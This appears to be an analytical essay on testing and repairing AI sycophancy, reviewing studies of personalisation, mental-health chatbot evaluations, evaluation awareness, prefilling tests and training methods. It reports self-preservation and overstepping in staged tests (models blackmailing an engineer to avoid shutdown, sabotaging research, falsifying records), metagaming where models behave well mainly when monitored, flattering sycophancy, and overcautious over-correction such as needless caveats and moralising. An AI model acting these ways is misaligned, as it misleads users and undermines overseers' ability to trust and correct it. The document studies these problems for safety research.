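The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They had ChatGPT rewrite the posts as general situations any student might describe, then gave them to five models with and without the students' histories. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the responses, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of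 300.

The histories took two forms. In one, the model received a student's actual conversations. In the other, it received a memory profile, a summary of the student that a language model had extracted from those conversations, along with an instruction to personalise the response. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
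|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the least sycophantic of the models when they are tested without any history. With memory profiles, its sycophancy rate rises to about 75%, well above GPT 5.1's. Scenarios without a history could therefore mislead a developer about which model is better, as well as about how often each one fails.

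Part of the effect does not depend on the user. When Jain and colleagues substituted unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also suggest that the instruction to personalise may matter more than the information in the profile. If so, developers could reproduce much of the effect with invented profiles instead of private histories, though they would first need to check that invented profiles have the same effect as real ones.

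The experiment combined real histories with ten questions that the students never asked. Someone who had spent two weeks complaining about her sister might get a different response to a question about her sister than to one about a stranger's travel plans. The histories averaged only about 34,000 tokens, and a regular user could accumulate far more. They are still much longer than those in most public data. According to Jain and colleagues, WildChat averages only 2.5 turns per user.

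### Mental-health tests and 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared published test sets with records of real use. They studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work.

They first ran four existing test sets on Ash and several general-purpose models. Two were no longer informative because every model scored close to 100%. On a third, designed to elicit harmful content about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash's responses were harmful 6.2% of the time, compared with 18% to 52% for the general-purpose models.

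The last set measures how often a model directly answers 30 questions about suicide. Ash rarely did. Even when clinicians considered a question among the least risky, Ash answered it directly only about 5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models always did. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect caution or indiscriminate avoidance. This is a problem of construct validity, because the score doesn't distinguish a safe model from an evasive one.

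The researchers then randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all with users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide risk or self-injury. Ash's separate safety classifier had already detected 456 of these, and psychologists reviewed the rest. They confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of the 80, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources, such as a hotline number.

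Stamatis and colleagues report the remaining three cases as a failure rate of 0.38% (three out of 800). The 800 include hundreds of conversations that the classifier had handled or that involved no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases in which the user depended on the model's own response, the failure rate was about 4%.

Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the automated labels. They found six that involved suicide risk or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. This implies that Ash fails to give crisis resources when needed in fewer than about 0.5% of all conversations. But with only six relevant cases, the failure rate among users at risk could be as high as 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) at the 95% confidence level.

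The real conversations contained details a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, with red meaning they were about to act. When the user later mentioned only the symbols, the safety classifier missed them, but the model applied the user's earlier definitions and gave crisis resources. In one of the three failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but didn't offer a hotline. The user had received crisis resources a week earlier, and later wrote that the urge had gone away. It is debatable whether Ash's response was adequate, and someone who read only that conversation would have missed much of the relevant information.

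The comparison doesn't show that the test sets made wrong predictions. The test sets measured harmful content, directness and refusals, while the study of real conversations measured whether users received crisis resources. The test sets also tested the model alone, whereas real users had the whole app, including its safety classifier. To measure ecological validity directly, researchers would have to grade test and real responses for the same behaviour across several products, but only Ash's real conversations were available.

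### Tests that models can recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, also threatens ecological validity. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment on how recognisable various tests are. The experiment compared real ChatGPT traffic with traditional tests and with deployment simulation, which takes a representative sample of past real conversations and regenerates the next response.

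GPT-5.2 produced the responses in all three settings. The researchers then gave each complete conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, the detector, and asked whether the conversation came from ordinary use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor its behaviour).

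| Source of conversations | Detector labels it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of mathematical, research and coding ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

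The detector relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real traffic often involved students asking for help with assignments or users informally testing the model.

The similarity between real traffic and deployment simulation is not very surprising, because real users wrote the messages in both, but it does show that regenerating the last response added few clues. The figures near 100% may not apply to a well-written synthetic conversation about a sister, since none of the traditional tests consisted of ordinary requests for advice. A developer could check whether they do by running the same detector on a mixture of training scenarios and real conversations.

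### What a model might learn from recognisable scenarios

If synthetic scenarios are easy to recognise, a model could learn to behave well only in conversations that look like them. If training reduced the rate of sycophancy from 25% to 5% in conversations that look like tests, and had no effect on others, a traditional test would show nearly the whole improvement. In production traffic, where about 5.4% of conversations look like tests, the rate would fall only to 23.9%. Deployment simulation would reveal the problem because, as in production, only about 5% of its conversations look like tests.

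Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI raise a similar concern in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They argue that a model that behaves well mainly because it believes it is being monitored may misbehave when it believes it isn't. They add that repairing failures found in real use could make this worse. Misbehaviour that occurs when nobody is monitoring the model is the most likely to survive, because developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and improve the model's scores on them.

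Good evidence supports parts of this argument. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no alignment training. In earlier experiments with o3, such reasoning also affected how often the model misbehaved. Later training intended to improve the model's conduct did not reliably remove metagaming, which fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in a test with an impossible coding task.

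These experiments do not directly show that training on synthetic scenarios against a failure such as sycophancy produces good behaviour only in similar scenarios. That is an inference, because none of them trained one model on scenarios it could recognise as artificial and another on scenarios it could not, then compared how the two behaved with real users. Results from tests designed to tempt a model into deception may also have little bearing on relationship advice, where the model usually has no obvious reason to think about whether it is being monitored.

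A model can also detect a test without acting on that knowledge. The detector was asked directly whether the conversation was a test, but the model producing the response was not. The detector labelled almost all the coding and mathematics tests correctly, yet the responding model's reasoning on those tests never mentioned an alignment test. Students usually know when they are taking a mathematics exam, but their answers can still be good evidence of how much mathematics they know. OpenAI's researchers also found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour. Models sometimes reasoned at length about how they would be graded and still misbehaved.

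A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences its behaviour. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between an earlier version of o3 and the released one, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being tested.

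A developer repairing sycophancy could test directly whether the style of the scenarios affects the model's behaviour. The developer would write two versions of each scenario with the same facts, one tidy and explicit, the other with a real user's hesitations and digressions, and give both to the model before and after training. If sycophancy fell from 30% to 5% in the tidy version but only from 30% to 25% in the messier one, the model would have learned to respond partly to the style of the scenarios. The messier version might also be harder to understand, so the developer would need to check whether the model had grasped the facts.

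## Overfitting to the named failure

A model can do equally well on tidy and messy versions of its training scenarios and still have the fault its developers meant to remove. For example, a model trained on conversations in which users object to sound advice without good evidence might learn only the surface of these scenarios. It would then stand by its advice when a user writes "I disagree. You do not understand my brother", but give in to "ok but you dont know her".

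A model trained to fix a failure may learn the behaviour that the developers named without losing the underlying fault. For example, it may stand by its advice however users phrase their objections, but still treat one side of a story as the whole. If a user's first message lists six things her sister did wrong, the model immediately calls the sister manipulative.

The model may also over-correct. If the user pastes in a message where her sister admits ignoring her on purpose, the model may keep saying that two unanswered messages prove very little.

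### Telling the outcomes apart

A developer can distinguish these outcomes with four test sets, written before training and kept out of the training data. The failure rates in this table are invented. The model fails if it sides with the user too readily, except in the bottom row, where it fails if it refuses to change its answer.

| Test set | Before training | Learned the surface | Learned only the named behaviour | Over-corrected | Repaired |
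|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenarios in the training style | 30% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Weak objections in real users' words | 30% | 27% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| One-sided account, no objection | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 8% |
| Objection with good evidence | 10% | 10% | 11% | 45% | 10% |

All four trained models do equally well on new scenarios in the training style, so a developer who ran only that test might release any of them. The model that learned only surface features fails on real users' wording, the one that learned only the named behaviour fails on one-sided accounts, and the one that over-corrected fails when users object with good evidence. Actual models will often have a mixture of these problems, since a model can be too stubborn in tidy conversations and still give in during messy ones.

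To write the objections with good evidence, developers need cases where they know who is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses simple arithmetic. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 6, that is correct disagreement. If the user believes it is 6 and the model answers 5, that is incorrect disagreement, and if both say 6, the agreement is genuine. A test in which every user is mistaken cannot detect incorrect disagreement, so a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

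Personal advice has no answer key, but the writer of a synthetic scenario can supply part of one, which isn't possible with a real transcript. For example, if a user's sister isn't replying, the developer could first decide why, then decide how much of the reason the user knows and mentions. The grader would receive the full facts and judge whether the model's confidence matched the evidence the user gave it.

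### Training against staged blackmail

Some of the best evidence on narrow training comes from a failure that Anthropic found in staged tests rather than production traffic. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour from Claude.

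The tests are honeypots, which give a model a goal and an opportunity to pursue it unethically. In three of them, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write many scenarios with a similar structure. They used a grader to remove any transcripts in which the assistant did what the scenario tempted it to do, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on the remaining 10,000 or so. The rate fell only to 15%, a surprisingly small improvement given that every transcript showed the desired behaviour in a situation much like the test.

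They then kept the same kind of scenario but changed the responses. They generated the new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

The assistant declined to misbehave in both kinds of transcript. In one example written without the extra instructions, it spends most of its reasoning on how a rival system threatens its goals, then rules out sabotage in a sentence. In one written with them, it explains that changing performance data would falsify records, and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

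The most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice. It contained no honeypots, where the AI itself faces the dilemma. In one conversation, a security specialist at an electricity grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold and suggests first finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

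| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned responses | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set matched the largest honeypot set with about 1/28 as much text. It also produced the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misconduct.

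Claude wrote the advice set in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review and rewrite the message, for example if the user gives far more background than a real person would.
5. Generate a response, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
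6. Show the whole exchange and the relevant section to Claude again, and have it rewrite the response.

Without the rewriting of users' messages in step 4, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the rate for the full process. Without the rewriting of responses in step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Using situations far from the test was therefore not enough. Without rewritten responses, training on advice about users' dilemmas did no better than training on the honeypot scenarios, although the honeypot set was ten times as large.

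Realistic messages may still matter despite the small effect of step 4. The honeypots are themselves artificial, so they don't test whether a model has learned to cope with the way real people write. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with real people, training with more realistic simulated users made a clear difference.

Anthropic used the honeypot scenarios to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have learned to avoid the named behaviour while keeping some of the underlying fault. The released models differ in many other ways, but the experiments on Sonnet 4 support the same interpretation. Training on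 honeypots reduced misbehaviour in similar tests but not on the broader measures that Kutasov and colleagues had held back.

They conclude that direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). They consider blackmail in the tests a symptom of a broader problem. Training on copies of the test is then risky because it can improve the score while leaving most of the broader problem in place, and the developers lose a way of detecting it.

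It is unclear whether sycophancy is a narrow problem or a broad one. Anthropic's figures suggest that in many sycophantic conversations about relationships the user raises no objection, which points to a broader fault than giving in to unsupported objections. The gains in other domains in Anthropic's guidance study are consistent with a broad repair, but they don't establish one because the study had no control model.

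The blackmail experiments also have limited relevance to advice. Refusing to blackmail someone is always right, so a model cannot refuse too often, and the honeypots cannot test for over-correction. Over-correction is possible in advice, where a model that never changes its mind about a user's sister will sometimes be wrong.

### A repair that carried over to new coding problems

Training on a narrow set of failures can also produce a broader improvement. In *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) describe an effort to improve the programming ability of a 7-billion-parameter model already in use. They call their method failure-driven synthesis and stress that the basic approach is standard.

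They began with 65 competitive programming tasks from Codeforces. Because a model may fail a task once by bad luck, they ran three rounds of three attempts and kept only the tasks that it failed all nine times. This left 43 stable failures. A task that the model solves with probability p on each attempt has a (1 − p)⁹ chance of counting as a stable failure. That is 39% for a task it solves a tenth of the time, but only 0.2% for one it solves half the time.

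A language model labelled each failure with the programming concepts needed to solve it, and another wrote new problems that used those concepts. Rajbahadur and colleagues kept 4,064 of about 41,000 problems after removing near-duplicates and those that a grader marked as incoherent or unsolvable. A stronger model, the teacher, then tried to solve each problem up to four times. Many of its attempts were unusable at first, partly because the example test cases contradicted the problem statements. Correcting the test cases and restating each problem's constraints to the teacher raised the number of usable solutions from 3,412 to 9,697.

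For the main experiment, they replaced 3,412 examples in the model's training mixture with the same number of new ones. The chance that a single attempt would pass all the hidden tests rose from 12.6% to 15.2% on the Codeforces tasks and from 42.6% to 48.8% on the 175 tasks of LiveCodeBench v6. The LiveCodeBench tasks had not been used to find failures, so the model had evidently learned more than how to solve the original 43 tasks.

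It is less clear that the focus on failures caused the gain. The set made before the test cases were corrected started from the same failures and improved LiveCodeBench by 4.5 points under the same conditions. To measure the value of targeting failures, Rajbahadur and colleagues would have needed a third set of equally good problems, chosen without regard to what the model got wrong. They also trained only one model for each condition. Running each model 16 times on every task shows how much its answers vary, but not how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

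In production, a new set of examples also had to pass a regression gate, which blocks an update if it damages something else. The set had to improve results on both coding benchmarks without lowering scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, by more than one point. In the main experiment, AIME rose by 4.4 points and MATH fell by 0.3.

Developers could build a similar gate for sycophancy, using objections backed by good evidence as test cases, and block any model that rejects them too often. With separate random samples for the old and new models, a developer needs about 200 cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful rejections from 10% to 20%, and about 3,800 per model for a rise from 10% to 12%.

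Selecting only stable failures would be a poor way to choose scenarios about sycophancy. A conversation in which the model gives in half the time would almost never qualify, yet it could cause a great deal of harm across many users. Such conversations are also the most useful for reinforcement learning, which needs the model to succeed sometimes. Because a teacher supplied the solutions, Rajbahadur and colleagues could use tasks that their model always failed.

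Coding also differs from advice in more basic ways. Developers can use hidden tests to check whether a program works, both when they look for failures and when they measure the repair. Rajbahadur and colleagues checked only that the teacher's solutions were valid Python, so some were probably wrong, but the final tests would have shown if this had ruined the training. In advice, the same grader may choose the failures, judge the training responses and score the result, so its blind spots would affect every step. Over-correction also has no clear counterpart in programming, since a program cannot pass its tests too well. Rajbahadur and colleagues say that extending the method to subjects where answers are harder to verify would require stronger checks.

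### When the repair goes too far

Training against sycophancy can have this effect. Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on synthetic data could reduce sycophancy. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) review this and later work in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, and conclude that these fixes often make models reject correct statements by users and defend wrong answers against valid feedback.

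Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both sides of the problem. A model first answers a factual question. If it is right, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. If it is wrong, it receives a note with relevant evidence. This gives two rates:

yielding = correct answers abandoned under pressure / correct first answers

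updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / wrong first answers

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. A model that never changes its answer scores 0% on both.

Ma and colleagues trained four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to keep correct answers under pressure, and tested each on four datasets. Yielding fell in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, but updating got worse in nine of those 12, though sometimes only slightly. Updating suffered most when Llama 3.1 8B checked factual claims. Its updating rate fell by 54 points, while its yielding rate fell by 33. Training made Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure best beforehand, yield more often on all four datasets.

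They also found that the same parts of the models' networks tended to drive both behaviours, which may be why training against one often affects the other.

Before any training, all four models updated less often when the evidence came as the user's own claim instead of a reference note, by 7 to 15 points on average. This is particularly relevant to personal advice, because someone describing a quarrel with her sister rarely has a reference note, and almost everything the model knows about the quarrel comes from her. Training that makes the model more suspicious of users' claims could therefore do more harm here than in a quiz.

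These were small models answering factual questions, and the trade-off may be different for a chatbot that writes long replies. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the size of the trade-off depends on how much a model can say before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even an uninformative "are you sure?" can help it notice its own mistake. Developers should therefore test for over-correction with replies of normal length, and shouldn't count every changed answer as sycophancy when the user objects without giving a reason.

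Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 provides the closest measurement for a leading commercial model. An investigator model probed Sonnet 5 in about 2,900 sessions, and a judge model scored the transcripts. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but scored slightly worse on a "wet blanket" measure of excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Anthropic calls the two changes "potentially linked". Staff who tried early versions also described a cooler, more reserved tone in personal conversations. Anthropic had previously found that Claude Haiku 4.5 could push back too much.

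This is modest evidence of over-correction. The wet blanket measure concerns tone, and a model can reject good evidence politely or agree in a discouraging way. The scores average over a wide range of scenarios, most of which have little to do with personal advice. The two models also differ in many ways besides the training against sycophancy.

Some users think the problem is much worse. The programmer Bram Cohen, in *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?*, complains that Claude has treated conversations as arguments since Opus 4.7, improving a little with Opus 4.8 before becoming "insufferable" with Fable. Cohen thinks it raises irrelevant objections, adds caveats about things the user never said and tries to have the last word. Cohen considers several possible causes, including a clumsy attempt to reduce sycophancy, excessive safety training, too many argumentative Reddit threads in the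 training data and a focus on coding.

Cohen is more confident about the cause in a later essay, *How To Align AI Properly*, which appears to be a response to Anthropic's study of personal guidance. Cohen argues that "be less sycophantic" is a poor instruction because relationship advice, spirituality and new scientific ideas each need their own detailed policy, written by people who know the subject. Cohen also thinks it is harmful to train the model not to give in when users insist on things it cannot verify.

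Cohen proposes that people write different versions of detailed guidelines, and that judges compare the resulting answers without knowing which version produced which. The developer would then put the best guidelines in the prompt, record the model's answers and train the model on those answers with the guidelines removed, a technique called context distillation.

There are good replies to some of this. Anthropic graded its models' responses against a constitution that also covers respect for people's autonomy, so it did not train them only to be less sycophantic. Kutasov and colleagues used a form of context distillation, so Anthropic was already familiar with the method. Users' annoyance is weak evidence, because people tend to prefer flattering answers and some would dislike even a perfect fix. Cohen reports that Opus 4.6 agreed that one of Fable's replies was obnoxious. But Opus 4.6 was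 about twice as sycophantic as its successor in Anthropic's test on relationship guidance, so its agreement is also weak evidence.

The point about unverifiable claims is harder to answer. The model can't check a user's claim that her sister admitted to ignoring her at Christmas, but it would be useless as an adviser if it ignored everything it couldn't check. It should usually accept her account of what her sister said and be more cautious about what she thinks her sister meant. An instruction not to give in to unsupported objections does not make that distinction, and neither would training scenarios in which the user is always wrong.

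### Showing the model where a correction stops

The most direct remedy is to include contrasting cases, in which the opposite behaviour is right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Every example was accurate, but without contrasting cases the model learned to confirm wrong answers as well.

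Researchers at Google DeepMind had a similar problem when they trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations in which it asked for clarification of unclear requests. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". They explain that if too much of the data has the form "if X then Y", the model can do well in training by always doing Y. In the same way, a model trained on too many examples of standing firm against unsupported objections can learn to stand firm against valid ones too.

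Ma and colleagues trained models on contrasting cases, some with unsupported pressure and others with genuine evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on factual claims, yielding to pressure fell by 26 points, compared with 33 when the model was trained on pressure alone. Updating on evidence rose by one point, whereas it had fallen by 54 with pressure alone. But joint training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, so including both kinds of case doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to tell them apart.

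The choice of contrast probably matters. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, observe that a language model asked to write new cases from a single failure tends to produce near-copies, with the same structure and slightly different wording. Their system, Forge, first describes the mechanism behind a failure and then writes four kinds of variant. For the conversation about the sister, these might be:

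| Variant | Purpose | Possible scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Same correction in a new setting | A colleague hasn't answered an email, and the user objects to the model's advice without adding evidence |
| Negative | The correction should not apply | The user shares a message in which the sister says she is ignoring her |
| Boundary | A small change reverses the right answer | "She does this all the time" becomes "she told me yesterday that she's doing it again" |
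| Stress | Distractions that should not matter | The same weak objection comes after two evenings of unrelated complaints |

In one of Yuan and Qian's examples, a system asked to name an actor answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's expected answer was his full name, Michael Andrew Fox. Training on more questions that required full names could have taught the system to give full names every time. The boundary variant kept the same clues but asked for the name he uses professionally, which made the original answer correct.

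Yuan and Qian designed Forge mainly to improve prompts, but they also used its data to train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization. Scores improved by 4 to 8 points in all three comparisons. Forge can check its questions and answers with tools such as a Wikipedia search, but a developer writing scenarios about family quarrels would need human judgement or a grader to decide whether a boundary case had crossed the boundary.

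Varied settings can help for a different reason. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 behaved badly in the honeypots largely because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When they gave it tools and a dramatic situation, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. They added more varied system prompts and tool descriptions to training conversations that contained harmful requests, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the honeypots improved faster. A developer repairing relationship advice could similarly add a memory profile, an uploaded screenshot or an unrelated first half to some scenarios.

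Varied scenarios aren't enough if they all call for the same habit. Google DeepMind's researchers reduced strange behaviour by mixing their synthetic conversations with the model's ordinary training data. Without the ordinary data, the model sometimes became worse at using tools, which the synthetic conversations never involved.

The researchers also developed a way to find repeated patterns before training. A language model reads batches of conversations and lists the habits it finds, such as opening with sympathy. The researchers merge the lists, then use a grader to count how often each habit appears in a larger sample. When they removed the conversations that opened with emotional validation and retrained the model, the share of its replies with such openings fell from 26% to 20%. Its score on a test of whether it would confirm a user's delusions hardly changed. A developer who looked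 only at the score for the target failure would have missed the habit.

A third remedy is to teach the model why one response is better than another. The results for rewritten responses in *Teaching Claude Why* support this, and so does a separate experiment in which Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but the rate of blackmail in the tests fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't fully understand why the documents work. They believe it matters that many of the stories showed an AI with good psychological habits, such as setting healthy boundaries, but think any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

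For sycophancy, an explanation could state the evidence the model has and what would change its answer. The reply might say that the sister's behaviour at Christmas makes deliberate silence more likely, that a busy weekend would produce the same silence, and that a phone call could settle it, instead of repeating that two unanswered messages prove little. A model trained on many such replies has some chance of learning to weigh evidence, which would help it resist weak objections and accept good ones.

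Beigi and colleagues rewarded this kind of reasoning directly. For each step in a model's reasoning, they measured how much it reduced uncertainty about the correct answer Y*:

reward for step t = H(Y* | steps before t) − H(Y* | steps up to and including t)

Here H is entropy, which is high when many answers seem about equally likely and zero when one is certain. The method made models less likely both to abandon correct answers and to accept users' errors. But it requires a known correct answer, so developers could apply it to advice only in scenarios where they had settled the facts in advance.

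Models can also learn to repeat explanations without following them. The models at Google DeepMind learned to list the values in their training documents before they reliably acted on them. A model could likewise learn to say that it has heard only one side of the story and still take the user's side. A grader that only checks for the caveat would pass that reply, so graders need to judge the advice too.

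## Testing a fix on real conversations that went wrong

Developers can also test a fix on real conversations that an earlier model handled badly. But these conversations are far from typical, and the way developers choose them can make a new model look much better than it is.

### How prefilling works

The usual method is prefilling, which Anthropic used to test its repair of relationship advice. It has five steps:

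1. Collect real conversations that users have agreed to share.
2. Choose a response to study and cut the conversation just before it. What remains is the prefix.
3. Give the prefix to the new model in the normal chat format, which presents the old model's replies as the assistant's own.
4. Have the new model write the next response.
5. Grade the response, and repeat with other conversations.

For example, if the old model called the sister's silence manipulative, the new one must in effect correct its last reply for going too far.

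The result is a recovery rate, the share of cases in which the new model gets a conversation back on course after an older model went wrong. A model with a poor recovery rate can still rarely go wrong in a fresh conversation, because it might never have called the silence manipulative itself. Recovery still matters to users because some return to an old conversation after the developer has replaced the model, and because every model makes mistakes of its own that it should correct.

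A developer could measure how much the old reply contributes to the failure by replacing it with a sensible one and running the new model on both versions. If the model fails 60% of the time after the bad reply and 15% after the sensible one, the bad reply causes most of the failures. If it fails 60% of the time after both, the user's messages are probably the cause. This test works only if the user's next message still makes sense after the replacement.

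### Anthropic's results of December 2025

In December 2025 Anthropic published results for its Claude 4.5 models on two subjects, suicide and self-harm, and sycophancy. It ran the tests without the system prompt that users of claude.ai normally get. These are the shares of appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm:

| Model | Single messages showing clear risk | Synthetic conversations | Prefilled real conversations |
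|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The models perform almost the same on single messages, but Opus 4.5 does much better than Opus 4.1 in both kinds of longer conversation. The rate of inappropriate handling fell from 44% to 14% in the synthetic conversations and from 64% to 9% in the prefilled ones.

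The synthetic figures are rough. Anthropic later gave a margin of error of 10 percentage points for Opus 4.5's 86%, which implies a sample of about 50 conversations. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic ran each scenario in its synthetic multi-turn tests ten times, so the sample may have covered only about five different scenarios on suicide and self-harm.

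The results for sycophancy are much harder to reconcile. The synthetic test was an automated audit like the one Anthropic later ran on Sonnet 5. In that test, all three 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. But when Anthropic prefilled the models with older real conversations, Opus 4.5 course-corrected appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

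Anthropic acknowledges that all three models have a lot of room for improvement, and thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Haiku 4.5's training emphasised pushback, which Anthropic found could sometimes feel excessive to users. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, and believes this probably explains Opus 4.5's lower score.

The explanation is plausible, but the test can't show whether Haiku 4.5 has better judgement than Opus 4.5 or just objects more often. To find out, Anthropic would also need to test prefixes in which the earlier model was right to agree.

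### Why the two sycophancy results are not directly comparable

The synthetic result is a reduction relative to Opus 4.1, but Anthropic gave no prefilled result for that model. Opus 4.5's 10% rate of correcting course could therefore be a fivefold improvement, if Opus 4.1 would have done so 2% of the time, or a decline, if Opus 4.1 would have done so 15% of the time.

The tests also measure different abilities. In the synthetic conversations, the model writes all its own replies, so it can do well by never becoming sycophantic. In the prefilled ones, it has to stop. Suppose a model's chance of turning sycophantic at any point in a sound conversation falls from 5% to 1%, while its chance of recovering at each later turn stays at 10%. In a very long conversation, the share of sycophantic turns is:

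chance of lapsing / (chance of lapsing + chance of recovering)

This falls from 33% to 9%, a cut of 73%, but a prefilling test would show no change. Both of Anthropic's results could therefore be correct. A low recovery rate would still be a serious problem, because with a 10% chance of recovery per turn, a lapse lasts ten turns on average, compared with fewer than three at 37%.

The tests also covered different subjects. The synthetic score for Opus 4.5 averages about 1,800 sessions on roughly 600 scenarios, covering many kinds of misconduct besides sycophancy. The system card describes what seems to be the same prefilling test, or a similar one, with 260 responses in conversations where users seemed disconnected from reality. Some believed they had made great scientific discoveries or had supernatural experiences. Agreement may be especially hard to avoid in such conversations.

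Anthropic's two descriptions of the prefilled conversations do not quite match. In the system card, Anthropic reports choosing conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic, but in the December post it reports using a broad set of older conversations without filtering for inappropriate responses. If the post is right, some of the conversations may have contained nothing to correct, and it is unclear how the grader would have counted those. If the card is right, an earlier Claude model had failed in every conversation, which is why Anthropic expects the scores to understate typical performance. The grader described in the card was Opus 4.1, which had done much worse than the 4.5 models in the synthetic sycophancy test, so it may have missed some flattery.

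### Newer system cards

Anthropic repeated the prefilling test on suicide and self-harm for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Opus 4.6 had the best result so far, but its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error. Scores are now above 90%, so the test can show little further progress. Anthropic's experts also found faults in Opus 4.6 that the scores did not fully reflect. For example, it suggested substitutes for self-harm without evidence that they work, and gave inaccurate information about helplines' confidentiality policies.

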